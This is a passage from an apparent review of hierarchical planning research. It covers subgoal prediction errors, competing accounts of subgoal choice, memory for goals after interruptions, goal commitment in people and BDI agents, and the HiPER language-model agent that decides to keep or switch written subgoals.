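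Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the truck is 5 steps from the package and 10 from the house. The truck takes one step, and the package jumps to 7 steps away, leaving 9 steps to the house as expected. The ordinary prediction error is $0.9 \times 0.9^9 - 0.9^{10} = 0$. The subgoal prediction error is $0.9 \times 0.9^7 - 0.9^5$, or about −0.16. If the package had landed 2 steps away instead, with the house still 9 steps away, the subgoal error would have been about +0.14.

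In the first experiment, nine people each made about 190 deliveries while Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues recorded their brain activity with EEG. When the package jumped farther away, the voltage over the top of the head was lower than after a jump that changed neither distance. Earlier studies had found a similar dip after ordinary bad news about rewards.

Two brain-imaging experiments followed. In one, with 30 people, activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region linked to negative prediction errors, rose with the size of the predicted subgoal error. In the other, with 14 people, the package sometimes jumped closer. When it did, activity rose in the right nucleus accumbens, which often responds to unexpectedly good outcomes. The left nucleus accumbens showed no significant effect.

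If people found picking up the package rewarding, a flat agent would also respond to the jumps, which would explain these results more simply. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues tested this by letting 22 people choose which of two packages to deliver. If picking one up were rewarding, people should have preferred the closer package. Instead, their choices depended strongly on the total distance to the house and not noticeably on the distance to the package, as pseudo-reward predicts.

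A jump also draws attention, but earlier studies had linked such shifts of attention to a rise in voltage, and this signal was a dip. The more serious limitation is that people already knew how to do the task, so the experiments show that the brain registers progress towards a subgoal, but not that it learns from the signal, as an option does. Botvinick and Weinstein cite a later imaging study by Diuk and colleagues that also found prediction errors at both levels.

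### Three accounts of a good subgoal

The package was an obvious subgoal, but in most tasks people have to find their own. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) showed that they are good at it. Forty people learned the layout of a ten-place town by memorising which places were next to each other, without seeing a map. They then chose where to put a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. The town had two halves joined by a single road, and people chose the two places at the ends of that road 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjusting for chance.

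In a second town, where one place linked the two halves, ten people had to name any one place on the shortest route between two others. They tended to name the linking place, and to name it first when asked to list the whole route in any order. This suggests that they planned how to get from one half to the other before they filled in the steps.

Researchers have proposed at least three accounts of what makes such places good subgoals. They can be compared on a small map with six places. A, B and C are all connected to one another, as are D, E and F, and a single road from C to D joins the two triangles. The 30 possible trips, counting each direction separately, are equally likely.

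Solway and colleagues argue that the best hierarchy is the one that makes the right behaviour easiest to discover. They treat each possible hierarchy $H$ as a statistical model and ask how probable the shortest routes $D$ would be if the agent picked its policies at random:

$$P(D \mid H) = \prod_i \frac{1}{n_i}$$

The product covers every decision the agent has to get right, and $n_i$ is the number of choices at decision $i$. If several routes use the same subtask, the decisions inside it count only once. The most probable hierarchy also gives the shortest description of the routes, where decision $i$ takes $\log_2 n_i$ bits.

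Without subtasks, the 30 routes involve 20 decisions at A, B, E or F, with two choices each, and 34 at C or D, with three. Specifying these decisions takes 73.9 bits. If each triangle has a subtask for crossing to the other, an agent going from A to E no longer has to decide what to do at C, but it has one more choice at A and at D. The 30 routes then involve 20 decisions with three choices and 22 with four, and specifying the two subtasks takes another 7.2 bits, for a total of 82.9. By this measure, the map is too small for subtasks to be worthwhile. They are worthwhile in the ten-place town, where the best division is at the road between the two halves.

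Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, suggest that people assume the world consists of clusters and try to infer them. Given a map $G$, the probability of a hierarchy is

$$P(H \mid G) \propto P(G \mid H)\, P(H)$$

The prior $P(H)$ favours few clusters, but not so strongly that everything ends up in one. $P(G \mid H)$ is high when places in the same cluster have many connections and places in different clusters have few, apart from one "bridge" between each pair of linked clusters. The ends of the bridges are the natural subgoals.

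With Tomov and colleagues' settings, the prior favours a single cluster of six places over two clusters of three by 30 to 1. The pattern of roads favours the two triangles by about 106 to 1, because every possible road inside the triangles exists and only one of the nine possible roads between them does. Combining these ratios makes the two triangles joined by a bridge about 3.5 times as probable as a single cluster, so C and D are the subgoals.

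The third account is about the effort of planning. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that a good set of subgoals $Z$ keeps both the route and the search for it short. Let $R(s,z)$ be minus the expected number of moves from $s$ to $z$, minus the expected number of steps needed to find that route. The value of being at $s$ with goal $g$ is then

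$$V_Z^g(s) = \max_{z \in Z \cup \{g\}} \left[R(s,z) + V_Z^g(z)\right]$$

and the best set of subgoals has the highest average value over all trips. Because the planner can always choose $g$ itself, it uses a subgoal only when that helps.

Which subgoals help depends on how the planner searches. One method, iterative deepening, tries every one-move route, then every route of up to two moves, and so on, so the number of moves it tries grows quickly with distance. On the trip from A to E, it tries 12.5 moves on average before it finds the three-move route. If it first looks for a route to D and then for one from D to E, it tries an average of only 7.5 and finds a route that is just as short. Over all 30 trips, making either C or D available as a subgoal lowers the average total of moves and search from 7.7 to 6.2, while making any of the other four places available doesn't lower it.

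Other search methods give different results. Breadth-first search, which records every place it has visited, does slightly more work from A to E with a subgoal. A random walk is never faster with one, because it might otherwise reach the goal without passing through the subgoal.

### Which account fits people best

All three accounts pick C and D if the first has to divide the map, so a map like this can't be used to distinguish between them. Correa and colleagues therefore compared the accounts on all 11,117 connected maps with eight places. They found that iterative deepening favours almost the same subgoals as betweenness centrality, a measure of how many shortest routes pass through a place.

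They then tested people on 30 of these maps, chosen at random from the 1,676 that suited the experiment. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 navigated efficiently enough to be included. Each person learned one map by making 60 trips, half of them one step long. The places appeared in a random order around a circle, so people could not infer the route from distances on the screen. They saw only the roads from their current location.

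Afterwards, they said which place they would visit along the way on each of ten trips, and which place, if any, they would set as a subgoal. Finally, they chose one place to teleport to if they did the task again. The table shows how much better each account predicted the answers than random guessing did, measured by a likelihood-ratio statistic. Higher numbers mean better predictions.

| Account | Place to set as a subgoal | Place to visit on the way | Place to teleport to |
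|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Easiest to learn (Solway and colleagues) | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Inferred clusters (Tomov and colleagues) | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| How often the person had visited each place | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

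Planning cost with iterative deepening did best of the three accounts, but betweenness did better on every question. Correa and colleagues think people may use something like betweenness as a shortcut for estimating planning cost. This shortcut only partly solves the problem, since calculating betweenness exactly means finding the shortest routes for every trip. The one-step trips had evened out the number of visits to each place, so people weren't simply naming the places they had visited most.

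The comparison puts the other two accounts at somewhat of a disadvantage, because both divide a map into regions, which Correa and colleagues had to turn into subgoals. Suppose a seventh place, M, lay halfway between C and D. M would be on more shortest routes than any other place, but an account based on regions has to put it on one side of the border, so M and its neighbour across the border would score equally well. For the first account, Correa and colleagues also had to rule out trivial divisions of their small maps, such as putting every place in one region.

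The experiment also did not test much of what the cluster account is meant to explain. Tomov and colleagues extended their model to group places that often occur in the same trip or give similar rewards. In a series of experiments, they found that both factors changed how people planned, even on maps whose roads suggested no particular clusters. The hierarchy of Solway and colleagues can in principle reflect which trips are common, but their tests used every possible trip.

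People's answers may not fully reflect how they plan, especially because the instructions during the trips suggested setting subgoals. But the answers had some link to behaviour. People who more often chose subgoals had taken shorter routes, and when a trip had several equally short routes, they were somewhat more likely than chance to have taken one through the place they later named.

### Counting lines instead of stations

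In Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues' *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network* (2016), the regions were part of the task. Twenty people learned an invented subway map with four coloured lines. In the brain scanner, they travelled from station to station without the map or the colours, seeing only the names of the current station and the destination at each step.

Balaguer and colleagues found that people responded more slowly when more line changes remained and when the route doubled back further on itself. Once the researchers accounted for these two factors, the number of stations remaining had no significant effect. If people had planned every station, they should have responded more slowly when more stations remained.

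Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the premotor cortex also rose with the number of line changes left. Premotor activity stayed high before a line change and dropped sharply afterwards, but it didn't drop when people passed through an interchange and stayed on the same line. The pattern of activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex also differed between lines, although nothing on the screen showed which line the person was on. This region therefore seems to keep track of the current stage of the plan, much as an agent stores its active option.

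Other regions tracked distance to the final destination. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex became more active as the number of remaining stations fell, regardless of line changes. The brain seems to represent distance to the goal in single steps and in stages at the same time.

Journeys with more line changes are also harder, so some of the activity may reflect general effort. Because Balaguer and colleagues taught people the lines, the experiment shows that people use a hierarchy when they have one, but not how they would discover one themselves.

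### Human-like preferences in trained networks

People might come to prefer central places without calculating anything like betweenness. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained small neural networks to produce shortest routes on the 30 maps from Correa and colleagues' experiment and on 50 larger ones. When a trip had several equally short routes, the training data included each equally often. The networks had no separate part for choosing subgoals and no instruction to favour any place.

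Transformers that write out a route from start to finish got 80% of trips they hadn't seen right, and transformers that fill in missing places in any order got 98%. When several routes were equally short, both types tended to choose the one through the most central places. The effect was small but appeared in every trained copy. It also appeared in recurrent networks and in transformers given a list of roads for a map they had never seen.

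Networks trained on random walks, or on walks that visit every place once, showed no such preference. Li and McClelland conclude that familiarity with a map isn't enough, and that the pressure to find efficient routes may be essential. Central places appear on many shortest routes, so a network that learns those routes also learns to expect central places. Training then spreads out the calculation that Correa and colleagues found took too much computation to do while planning.

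This suggests that a preference for central places needs no special mechanism, though choosing a subgoal may still need one. The transformer that could fill in a route in any order tended to fill in the less central places first or last and the central ones in between, whereas people start with the most important place. From the start, it predicted with high confidence that the central places belonged on the route, but its predictions of their exact positions were apparently less certain.

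The networks also learned from correct shortest routes, far more than a person sees in an experiment. Their preference for central places was strongest early in training and weakened as they mastered the maps. Li and McClelland predict that people's preference will also weaken with practice, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Subgoals for a single occasion

People differ from most hierarchical agents in how long they keep a subgoal. An option is usually a fixed skill that the agent learns over many attempts and then reuses. A person can also make up a subgoal for one occasion. Correa and colleagues give the example of someone who plans a route from work to the post office by way of a familiar café. Once the letter is in the post, that person no longer needs the café as a subgoal.

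The delivery experiment shows how the two can fit together. People used the same skill to fetch a package on every trip, but the package was often somewhere new and could move again before the truck arrived. The brain's response to a jump therefore can't have relied on values learned over many visits to that exact spot. A goal-conditioned policy similarly separates the skill from the current target.

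There is only indirect evidence about what happens to a subgoal or strategy after people have used it briefly. In *Credit assignment in hierarchical option transfer* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2022), people learned by trial and error which keys to press in response to pairs of shapes. After several blocks of practice, some of the correct answers changed. People made more mistakes at first, but when the original rules came back, they did as well as before the change. They had apparently built a new set of options for the changed rules without overwriting the old ones.

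Later, some people faced the same changed rules again, while others faced a new set. Those who had seen the rules before did no better. Li and colleagues suggest that people had created the new options but hadn't consolidated them enough to reuse them. The changed rules had lasted for only one block of 32 trials, so people may simply have forgotten them. The experiment also used sequences of key presses, which are closer to skills than to subgoals like a café on the way to the post office.

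Forming a subgoal for a single trip makes sense if it saves more effort than it takes to find. In the six-place example, using D as a subgoal shortens the search from A to E even if nobody ever makes the trip again. But Correa and colleagues point out that finding the best subgoals by checking every possibility takes more work than planning the trip without any. Someone who already knows which places are central can choose a subgoal with little effort, so even one used for a single trip may depend on knowledge built up over many others.

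## How people keep and resume a goal after an interruption

Someone who plans to walk to the post office by way of a café has had no practice at keeping the café in mind as a subgoal. If the phone rings on the way, they have to remember the subgoal after the call. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argued that people store a goal like any other memory, so it fades with time, competes with other memories, and comes back when something reminds them of it.

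Earlier theories often assumed that people store goals in a stack, like the one in Dietterich's taxi. Altmann and Trafton thought this assumed too good a memory, and used the Tower of Hanoi to show why. The player of this puzzle moves a tower of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest of four disks to peg C, the player must first get disk 3 to peg B, which requires disk 2 on C, which requires disk 1 on B. The player can carry out only the last of these goals immediately and has to come back to the others. The player spends five to ten seconds thinking about other things before needing "disk 3 to B" again. A stack would return that goal perfectly, but people usually forget a goal under those conditions unless something helps them remember it.

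### How a suspended goal fades

In the model, each goal has an activation level $m$, and memory returns whichever goal is most active at that moment:

$$m = \ln\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

Here, $n$ is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and $T$ is its age. A person who concentrates on a new goal can retrieve it about ten times a second, so tenths of a second are a convenient unit for $T$. After 1.5 seconds of concentration, $n$ and $T$ are both 15 and the activation is about 1.35. If the person then turns to something else for six seconds, $n$ stays at 15 while $T$ rises to 75, and the activation falls to 0.55. If the activation falls below zero, the person can't retrieve the goal without a reminder.

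Concentrating for longer makes a goal last longer, but it also makes old goals harder to get rid of. Activation fluctuates randomly, so an old goal sometimes comes to mind in place of the current one. If a new goal arises every $t$ tenths of a second and each gets the same amount of concentration, the most active old goal has an expected activation of about

$$m_{\text{old}} = \ln n - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln t - s\ln\left(\frac{1}{2s} - 1\right)$$

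where $s$ is the amount of noise, which Altmann and Trafton set to 0.3. They estimated that a new goal comes up about every seven seconds in the Tower of Hanoi, so $t = 70$. The two equations then give these results:

| Time spent concentrating on each goal | Age at which activation reaches zero | Lead over the most active old goal at the start |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 1.20 |
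| 1.5 seconds | 22.5 seconds | 0.65 |
| 3 seconds | 90 seconds | 0.30 |

A player who concentrates on a goal for half a second forgets it well before the next one arrives. A player who concentrates for three seconds remembers the goal, but also remembers all the earlier ones and is more likely to confuse them. Altmann and Trafton concluded that one to two seconds is about right. In data from an earlier experiment, players took about 2.4 seconds per goal on the moves that required planning, which leaves time to strengthen each goal and work out the next. Altmann and Trafton describe this comparison as only a ballpark check.

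Once a person has moved on to newer goals, a suspended goal needs a cue to become the most active again. The cue works only if the person thought about it together with the goal before suspending the goal. In the Tower of Hanoi, the disks can serve as cues. The player thinks about a disk when deciding where it should go, and sees it again when a move uncovers it. A simulation that used this cue could solve the puzzle without a goal stack, though Altmann and Trafton had no direct evidence that players rely on it.

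When a phone rings, people have a few seconds before the conversation starts, and the model implies that they should use this time to link their goal to something they will see after the call. Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, applied the same idea to things people intend to do later, where seeing an object can bring back the intention. For example, the best reminder to turn left at a café may be the sight of the café.

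### Longer interruptions and slower resumption

According to the activation equation, a goal's activation falls by about 0.35 each time its age doubles. The first few seconds of an interruption should therefore do the most harm, and a few more seconds at the end of a long one should hardly matter.

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, measured how quickly students resumed programming a simulated video recorder after an interruption. Every few seconds, the screen switched to a different task, in which they had to follow a moving aeroplane with the mouse. In the first experiment, students took an average of 1,548 milliseconds to make their first click after an interruption, compared with 949 milliseconds between clicks when they were not interrupted.

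In the second experiment, the interruptions lasted from 3 to 58 seconds. The average resumption lag closely followed the curve

$$L = 1032 + 189.4 \ln d$$

where $L$ is in milliseconds and $d$ is the length of the interruption in seconds. Every doubling of the interruption adds about 131 milliseconds. The next table compares this curve with the activation of a goal that someone has concentrated on for 1.5 seconds just before the interruption and doesn't rehearse during it.

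| Interruption | Activation at the end | Resumption lag on the fitted curve |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 seconds | 0.80 | 1,240 ms |
| 13 seconds | 0.22 | 1,518 ms |
| 58 seconds | −0.49 | 1,801 ms |

The first ten extra seconds of interruption add almost as much delay as the next 45. After 58 seconds, the goal in this example is too weak to retrieve unaided, but the students could use the recorder's display, which still showed the setting they had selected, and the cursor, which was where they had left it.

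The fit is impressive, but it is based on six averages from 11 people. The curve helps explain why earlier researchers often found that an interruption's length had no effect. In 1989, Tony Gillie and Donald Broadbent found that neither a 30-second nor a 2.75-minute interruption disrupted a computer game. If the curve continued that far, the longer interruption would add only about a third of a second, which is easy to miss when measuring performance over a whole task.

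People can also slow the loss by rehearsing the goal during the interruption, if the interrupting task leaves them free to do so. In a third experiment, Monk and colleagues found that the length of the interruption mattered more when the interrupting task was more demanding. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that both longer and more complex interruptions delayed people solving the Tower of London, a similar puzzle. The evidence on complexity is less consistent for visual search. In *A registered report on interruptions during visual search*, Seeligmüller, Wolfe and Röer (2026) cite studies in which harder interruptions delayed the search and another in which they made no difference. They suspect that researchers have mixed up the difficulty of seeing the material with the difficulty of remembering it.

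### Losing one's place

Resuming a task at the wrong step can do more harm than resuming it a second or two late. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave people a sequence of steps to perform from memory. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people went to the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Mistakes within the correct step did not become more likely, so the interruptions seem to have damaged people's memory of their place in the sequence, not their attention in general.

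In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, Radović and Manzey (2019) used a longer sequence. Each trial showed a letter, a number, a dot and a box, and participants had to answer eight questions about them in a fixed order, such as whether the dot was white or black. Between questions, the computer sometimes switched to a memory task for 6 or 30 seconds. Participants then had to resume at the right question, with nothing on the screen to show which one it was.

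After 6-second interruptions, resuming took 1,999 milliseconds longer than the same step normally took. After 30-second interruptions, it took 3,651 milliseconds longer. The share of resumptions at the wrong step rose from 6.8% to 22.3%. These effects are much larger than those in the video-recorder task, probably because the recorder's display showed part of the answer.

In many everyday tasks, the scene changes during an interruption. A driver who looks up from a phone finds the other cars in new places, so even a perfect memory of the old scene would not be enough. Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, asked 110 people to track five moving dots among seven others. During interruptions of up to 30 seconds, the dots were hidden but kept moving, and when they reappeared, all 12 looked the same.

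People with better working memory were more accurate after interruptions of every length. People better at visual search resumed faster, but only after interruptions of 15 or 30 seconds. Labonté and Vachon think that after a long interruption, people partly reconstruct the situation from what they can see, much as the taxi does after losing its stack. The evidence is indirect because it comes from differences between people, and nobody observed the reconstruction.

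### Whether a break between subtasks costs less

If people store a task as a hierarchy, the end of a subtask should be a good time to interrupt them. Someone who has just finished a subtask needs to remember only which one comes next, while someone interrupted partway through also has to remember how far they had got. In the coffee-making experiment, students made fewer errors when the interruption came at the end of a subtask.

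Radović and Manzey looked for the same effect in their eight-step task. One group learned the steps with the acronym WORTKLAU, which joins the German words for "word" and "theft" and divides the sequence into two halves. This group learned the order in about 15 minutes, compared with 19 for the group without the acronym. Its resumption cost was 1,765 milliseconds for interruptions between the two words and averaged 2,710 milliseconds at other positions. The group without the acronym showed no significant difference between these positions.

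However, part of this advantage may come from how the researchers calculated the time lost to interruptions. They subtracted the normal time for each step, and the first step after the boundary was the slowest in the acronym group even without an interruption. Without the subtraction, the advantage shrinks from 945 milliseconds to about 390. Both groups, with and without the acronym, also made fewer sequence errors at the boundary after long interruptions. A second experiment gives better evidence that the way people group the steps matters. Radović and Manzey wrote the acronym as WORT-KLAU, and the hyphen made people more resilient to interruptions at the boundary.

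Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025), in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, tried to test the timing of interruptions more precisely. Participants made six quick decisions about digits, such as whether a digit was odd or even, in an order displayed throughout at the top of the screen. The researchers chose the sequences so that people would tend to group the decisions into two sets of three. Interruptions of 2 or 4 seconds came before the second, third or fourth decision.

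| Interruption | Position in the sequence | Extra time to resume |
|---|---|---:|
| Before the second decision | Within the first group | 485 ms |
| Before the third decision | Within the first group | 639 ms |
| Before the fourth decision | Between the two groups | 515 ms |

An interruption between the groups was significantly less disruptive than one before the third decision, but no less disruptive than one before the second. The later version of the memory-for-goals model predicts that interruptions become more disruptive with each completed step, because each step leaves another memory that the person could mistake for the latest one. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that people also remember completing the first group as a whole, which would help them find the start of the second.

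The extra time after an interruption is again calculated by subtracting the time people took without one. Without an interruption, they took about 1,378 milliseconds over the fourth decision and 1,199 over the third. The fourth presumably took longer because they were preparing the second group. Adding the extra time gives about 1,890 milliseconds for the fourth decision and 1,840 for the third, so people didn't respond faster after an interruption between the groups. They may have done some of their usual preparation while recovering from the interruption.

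The experiments therefore give moderate support to the idea that people group steps and use the groups to find their place after an interruption. They don't show that interruptions between subtasks are always easy to recover from, and a network without explicit goals could produce a similar pattern if it had learned the same groups.

### Unfinished tasks

In the 1920s, the psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed that an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person carries it out. Two of his students tested this by interrupting people during simple tasks such as puzzles. Bluma Zeigarnik reported in 1927 that people remembered the unfinished tasks better than the finished ones. A year later, Maria Ovsiankina reported that people tended to go back to unfinished tasks without being asked.

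*Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) combined the results of 59 publications on the two effects. It did not find the Zeigarnik effect. Across 38 publications, people recalled 0.99 unfinished tasks for every finished one. The ratio in Zeigarnik's own data was 1.61, lower than the 1.9 originally published.

Zeigarnik obtained the higher figure by calculating a ratio for each person and then averaging the ratios. This method favours unfinished tasks. Suppose one person recalls six unfinished tasks and three finished ones, and another recalls three unfinished and six finished. Their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, although together they recalled nine of each.

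The effect may still occur in some circumstances. The ratio was 1.07 when experimenters created a relaxed atmosphere, 0.96 in neutral conditions, and 0.88 when they presented the tasks as a test of ability. Ghibellini and Meier suggest that failing a test threatens some people's self-image, so they recall their successes instead. These differences are small, though, and individual studies have produced conflicting results about who shows the effect.

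Some later experiments also seemed to support a special memory for intentions. People who had learned two short scripts recognised words from the one they were about to act out faster than words from the one they would watch someone else perform. Altmann and Trafton suggest a simpler explanation, that participants rehearsed the script they would perform, since they had two seconds to do so between learning which one it was and taking the memory test.

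The evidence is stronger for the Ovsiankina effect, the tendency to resume interrupted tasks. Across 21 publications, people resumed them about 67% of the time when they had the opportunity, with rates ranging from 36% to 100%. In one older study, people usually resumed the task even when an interesting alternative was available. In another experiment, they resumed a puzzle less often if the experimenter had told them beforehand that they would be paid for taking part.

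Ghibellini and Meier compare the 67% with a chance rate of 50%, but that may not be the right comparison. Someone left alone in a room with a half-finished puzzle may pick it up out of boredom, so a fair test would also measure how often people start a new puzzle or return to one they have completed. In one experiment that looked at this, people did go on working with puzzles after solving them. Stangl and Riedl (2023), in *Interruption science as a research field*, cite research outside the laboratory in which people never went back to about a quarter of their interrupted activities.

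A 1969 study raises the possibility that people can resume a task without consciously remembering it. Some patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe amnesia, went back to an interrupted puzzle that they couldn't recall. They had 20 minutes to fill, and the experimenter may have influenced them, so this isn't strong evidence. A plausible explanation is that they didn't need to remember the goal because they could see from the half-finished puzzle what there was to do and how much was left. This may be why interruption can affect recall and resumption differently, since a recall test takes away the reminders people have when they can return to the task.

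### Sticking with a goal when a better one appears

People may also hold on to a goal too long. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, studied this with a game in which 30 people filled nets with seafood. On each turn, the game offered some quantity of octopus, crab and fish. A net could hold only one kind, so a player who switched lost everything already in it. Players earned a reward only for a full net.

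Suppose a net can hold 100 units and already contains 60 of octopus. If the game offers 5 units of octopus per turn and 25 of crab, finishing the octopus takes eight more turns, while starting again with crab takes four. Switching is better even though it throws away the 60 units already caught. The real game was harder because the offers changed from turn to turn, sometimes abruptly.

Holton and colleagues compared the players with a computer model that simulated many possible futures and chose whichever kind of seafood would fill the net fastest on average. The model predicted people's choices better than simpler rules did, but people were more reluctant to switch than it predicted. Their reluctance grew as the net filled, beyond what their progress could justify.

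The researchers also measured attention in a second session. Between turns, they briefly showed the three seafood symbols at random places on the screen and asked players where each one had been. Players located the symbol for their current goal faster and more accurately than the other two, although doing so didn't affect the game. Players with a larger accuracy advantage also tended to persist more, with a correlation of 0.50.

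As the net filled, this narrowing of attention made players respond less to all changes in the offers. Their response to attractive alternatives weakened more than their response to a collapse in the supply of what they were collecting.

Brain scans linked this behaviour to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Its activity between decisions tracked progress towards the current goal, and people with stronger tracking showed more commitment and more focused attention. A correlation can't show that the region causes commitment, so the team also tested 26 patients with brain damage. Those with damage in this region over-committed less and so did better at the game.

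This tendency may still help people outside the game. The game displayed every alternative on every turn and made players choose again each time, so commitment couldn't save them much effort. In most of life, people have to look for alternatives and judge their value. Holton and colleagues acknowledge that constantly re-evaluating a goal can take a lot of effort and be distracting.

### Commitment as a way to save thought

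The philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treats an intention as more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to take the 9 o'clock train stops weighing up whether to go, starts working out how to get to the station, and rules out a meeting at 9:15. People have limited time to think, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own future plans. An intention that they reconsidered at every moment would neither save them time nor help them coordinate.

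Intentions should therefore resist reconsideration, but not absolutely. Bratman judges a person's habit of reconsidering or keeping plans by how well it serves them over time. Even a good habit can sometimes lead someone to keep a plan they would have rejected if they had reconsidered it. Harb and colleagues build a similar idea into a reinforcement learning agent with a deliberation cost.

Bratman's work led to belief-desire-intention agents, computer programs that store their intentions separately from their beliefs and desires. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a formal account of what it takes to drop a goal in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). An agent has a *persistent goal* $p$ if three conditions hold:

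1. The agent believes that $p$ is not true now.
2. It wants $p$ to become true later.
3. It will keep wanting this at least until it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ can never become true.

Cohen and Levesque call this kind of commitment fanatical because the agent can give up only when it has succeeded or thinks success is impossible. They therefore add a weaker version in which the agent may also drop the goal if it comes to believe that $q$, its reason for having the goal, is false. In the key task, for example, the reason for wanting the key is that the door is locked.

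This standard is stricter than Sutton and colleagues' interruption rule, because an agent with a persistent goal may ignore a better alternative unless the absence of one is part of the reason $q$. The agent may also drop the goal because of a false belief. The definition describes when the agent may give up the goal, but not how often it should check.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied that question with simulations in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). Their agent moved around a grid where holes appeared and disappeared, and it scored points by reaching a hole in time. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* agent reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

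Bold agents did well when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time confirming plans that were still good. If a hole is ten moves away, each move takes one unit of time and planning takes two, a bold agent that plans once arrives after 12 units, while a cautious one that plans before every move arrives after 30. The advantage of boldness grew as planning took longer. When the world changed quickly and planning took little time, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a hole had gone or a better one had appeared.

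A rough calculation shows how the two costs trade off. Suppose planning takes $c$ units of time, the agent reconsiders every $k$ moves, and on each move there is a small probability $\lambda$ that its current target disappears. Planning adds $c/k$ to the cost of each move. A disappearance wastes about $k/2$ moves before the agent notices, which adds $\lambda k/2$. The total is lowest when

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda}}$$

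If planning takes two units and the target disappears on one move in 100, the agent should reconsider about every 20 moves. If the world changes four times as fast, it should reconsider every ten.

Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that reconsidered in response to events instead of at fixed intervals. A bold agent did better if it reconsidered as soon as its target disappeared. Checking whether one hole is still there takes much less work than comparing it with all the others. The players in the fishing game behaved somewhat like this as their nets filled. They often stayed when there was a better offer elsewhere, but could still switch if their own catch collapsed.

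## Language-model agents with explicit subgoals

Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent reconsidered its plan after every move. A language model can work similarly if it states its subgoal in words and decides before each action whether to keep it. In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do this in a simulated household and a simulated online shop.

Most language-model agents are flat. In ReAct, the usual format, the model reads the latest observation, reasons about it in text, takes one action and repeats the cycle. Its reasoning may include a subgoal, but nothing makes it keep to that subgoal on the next turn. For example, if its task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, it may go to the cabinet before it has found a cup.

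### A subgoal written in words

On each turn, a HiPER agent writes KEEP or SWITCH, then a subgoal, then an action. After KEEP, it copies its previous subgoal word for word. After SWITCH, it writes a new one, which should take only a few actions to achieve. The program that runs the agent puts this subgoal into the next prompt, along with the task, the current observation and the most recent actions. The agent can therefore keep a subgoal even after the prompt no longer includes the turn on which it first wrote it.

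If $q_t$ is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, the probability of what the agent writes on one turn is

$$\pi(q_t \mid s_t, o_{t-1})\;\pi(o_t \mid s_t)^{q_t}\;\pi(a_t \mid s_t, o_t)$$

The three factors are the probabilities of the decision whether to switch subgoals, of the subgoal if it is new, and of the action. Bacon and colleagues describe an agent with options in almost the same way, but here a single language model produces all three probabilities.

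| Part of an option | HiPER's version | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation set | The agent can start a subgoal on any turn | It can write a subgoal that it has no way to pursue |
| Policy | The model chooses actions with the subgoal in its prompt | It earns no reward for reaching the subgoal |
| Termination condition | The model writes KEEP or SWITCH | Nothing checks whether the agent reached the subgoal |
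| High-level policy | The model writes a new subgoal | It can write anything, so it can't compare every choice |

HiPER's subgoals differ most from options in how they end. A hallway option ends when the agent has actually left the room, but a HiPER subgoal ends when the model writes SWITCH. In one run, the agent had the subgoal "find and cool a cup" but switched as soon as it had picked up the cup, before cooling it. This did no harm, because its next step was to go to the fridge. But SWITCH can mean that the agent has finished a subgoal, has given up on it, or wrongly believes that it has finished.

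### Separate credit for planning and acting

The agent earns 10 points for completing the task and, apart from small penalties, nothing before that. To work out which decisions helped, Peng and colleagues train a second network to estimate two values. $V_{\text{high}}(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect if it writes a new subgoal in state $s$, and $V_{\text{low}}(s,o)$ is the return if it pursues subgoal $o$ from there. If a subgoal lasts $n$ turns and takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$, its basic credit is

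$$\delta = R + \gamma^n V_{\text{high}}(s') - V_{\text{high}}(s)$$

where $R$ is the discounted reward from those turns. Actions get credit in the same way, one turn at a time, using $V_{\text{low}}$. On the last turn of a subgoal, the calculation uses $V_{\text{high}}(s')$ as the next value, which links the two levels.

Suppose there is no discounting and the agent chooses "find a cup" when its expected return is 4. It opens an empty cabinet, and its expected return falls to 3. It goes to a countertop with a cup on it, and its expected return rises to 5. It then takes the cup and writes a new subgoal when its expected return is 6. The three actions are credited with −1, +2 and +1, and the subgoal is credited with 6 − 4 = 2.

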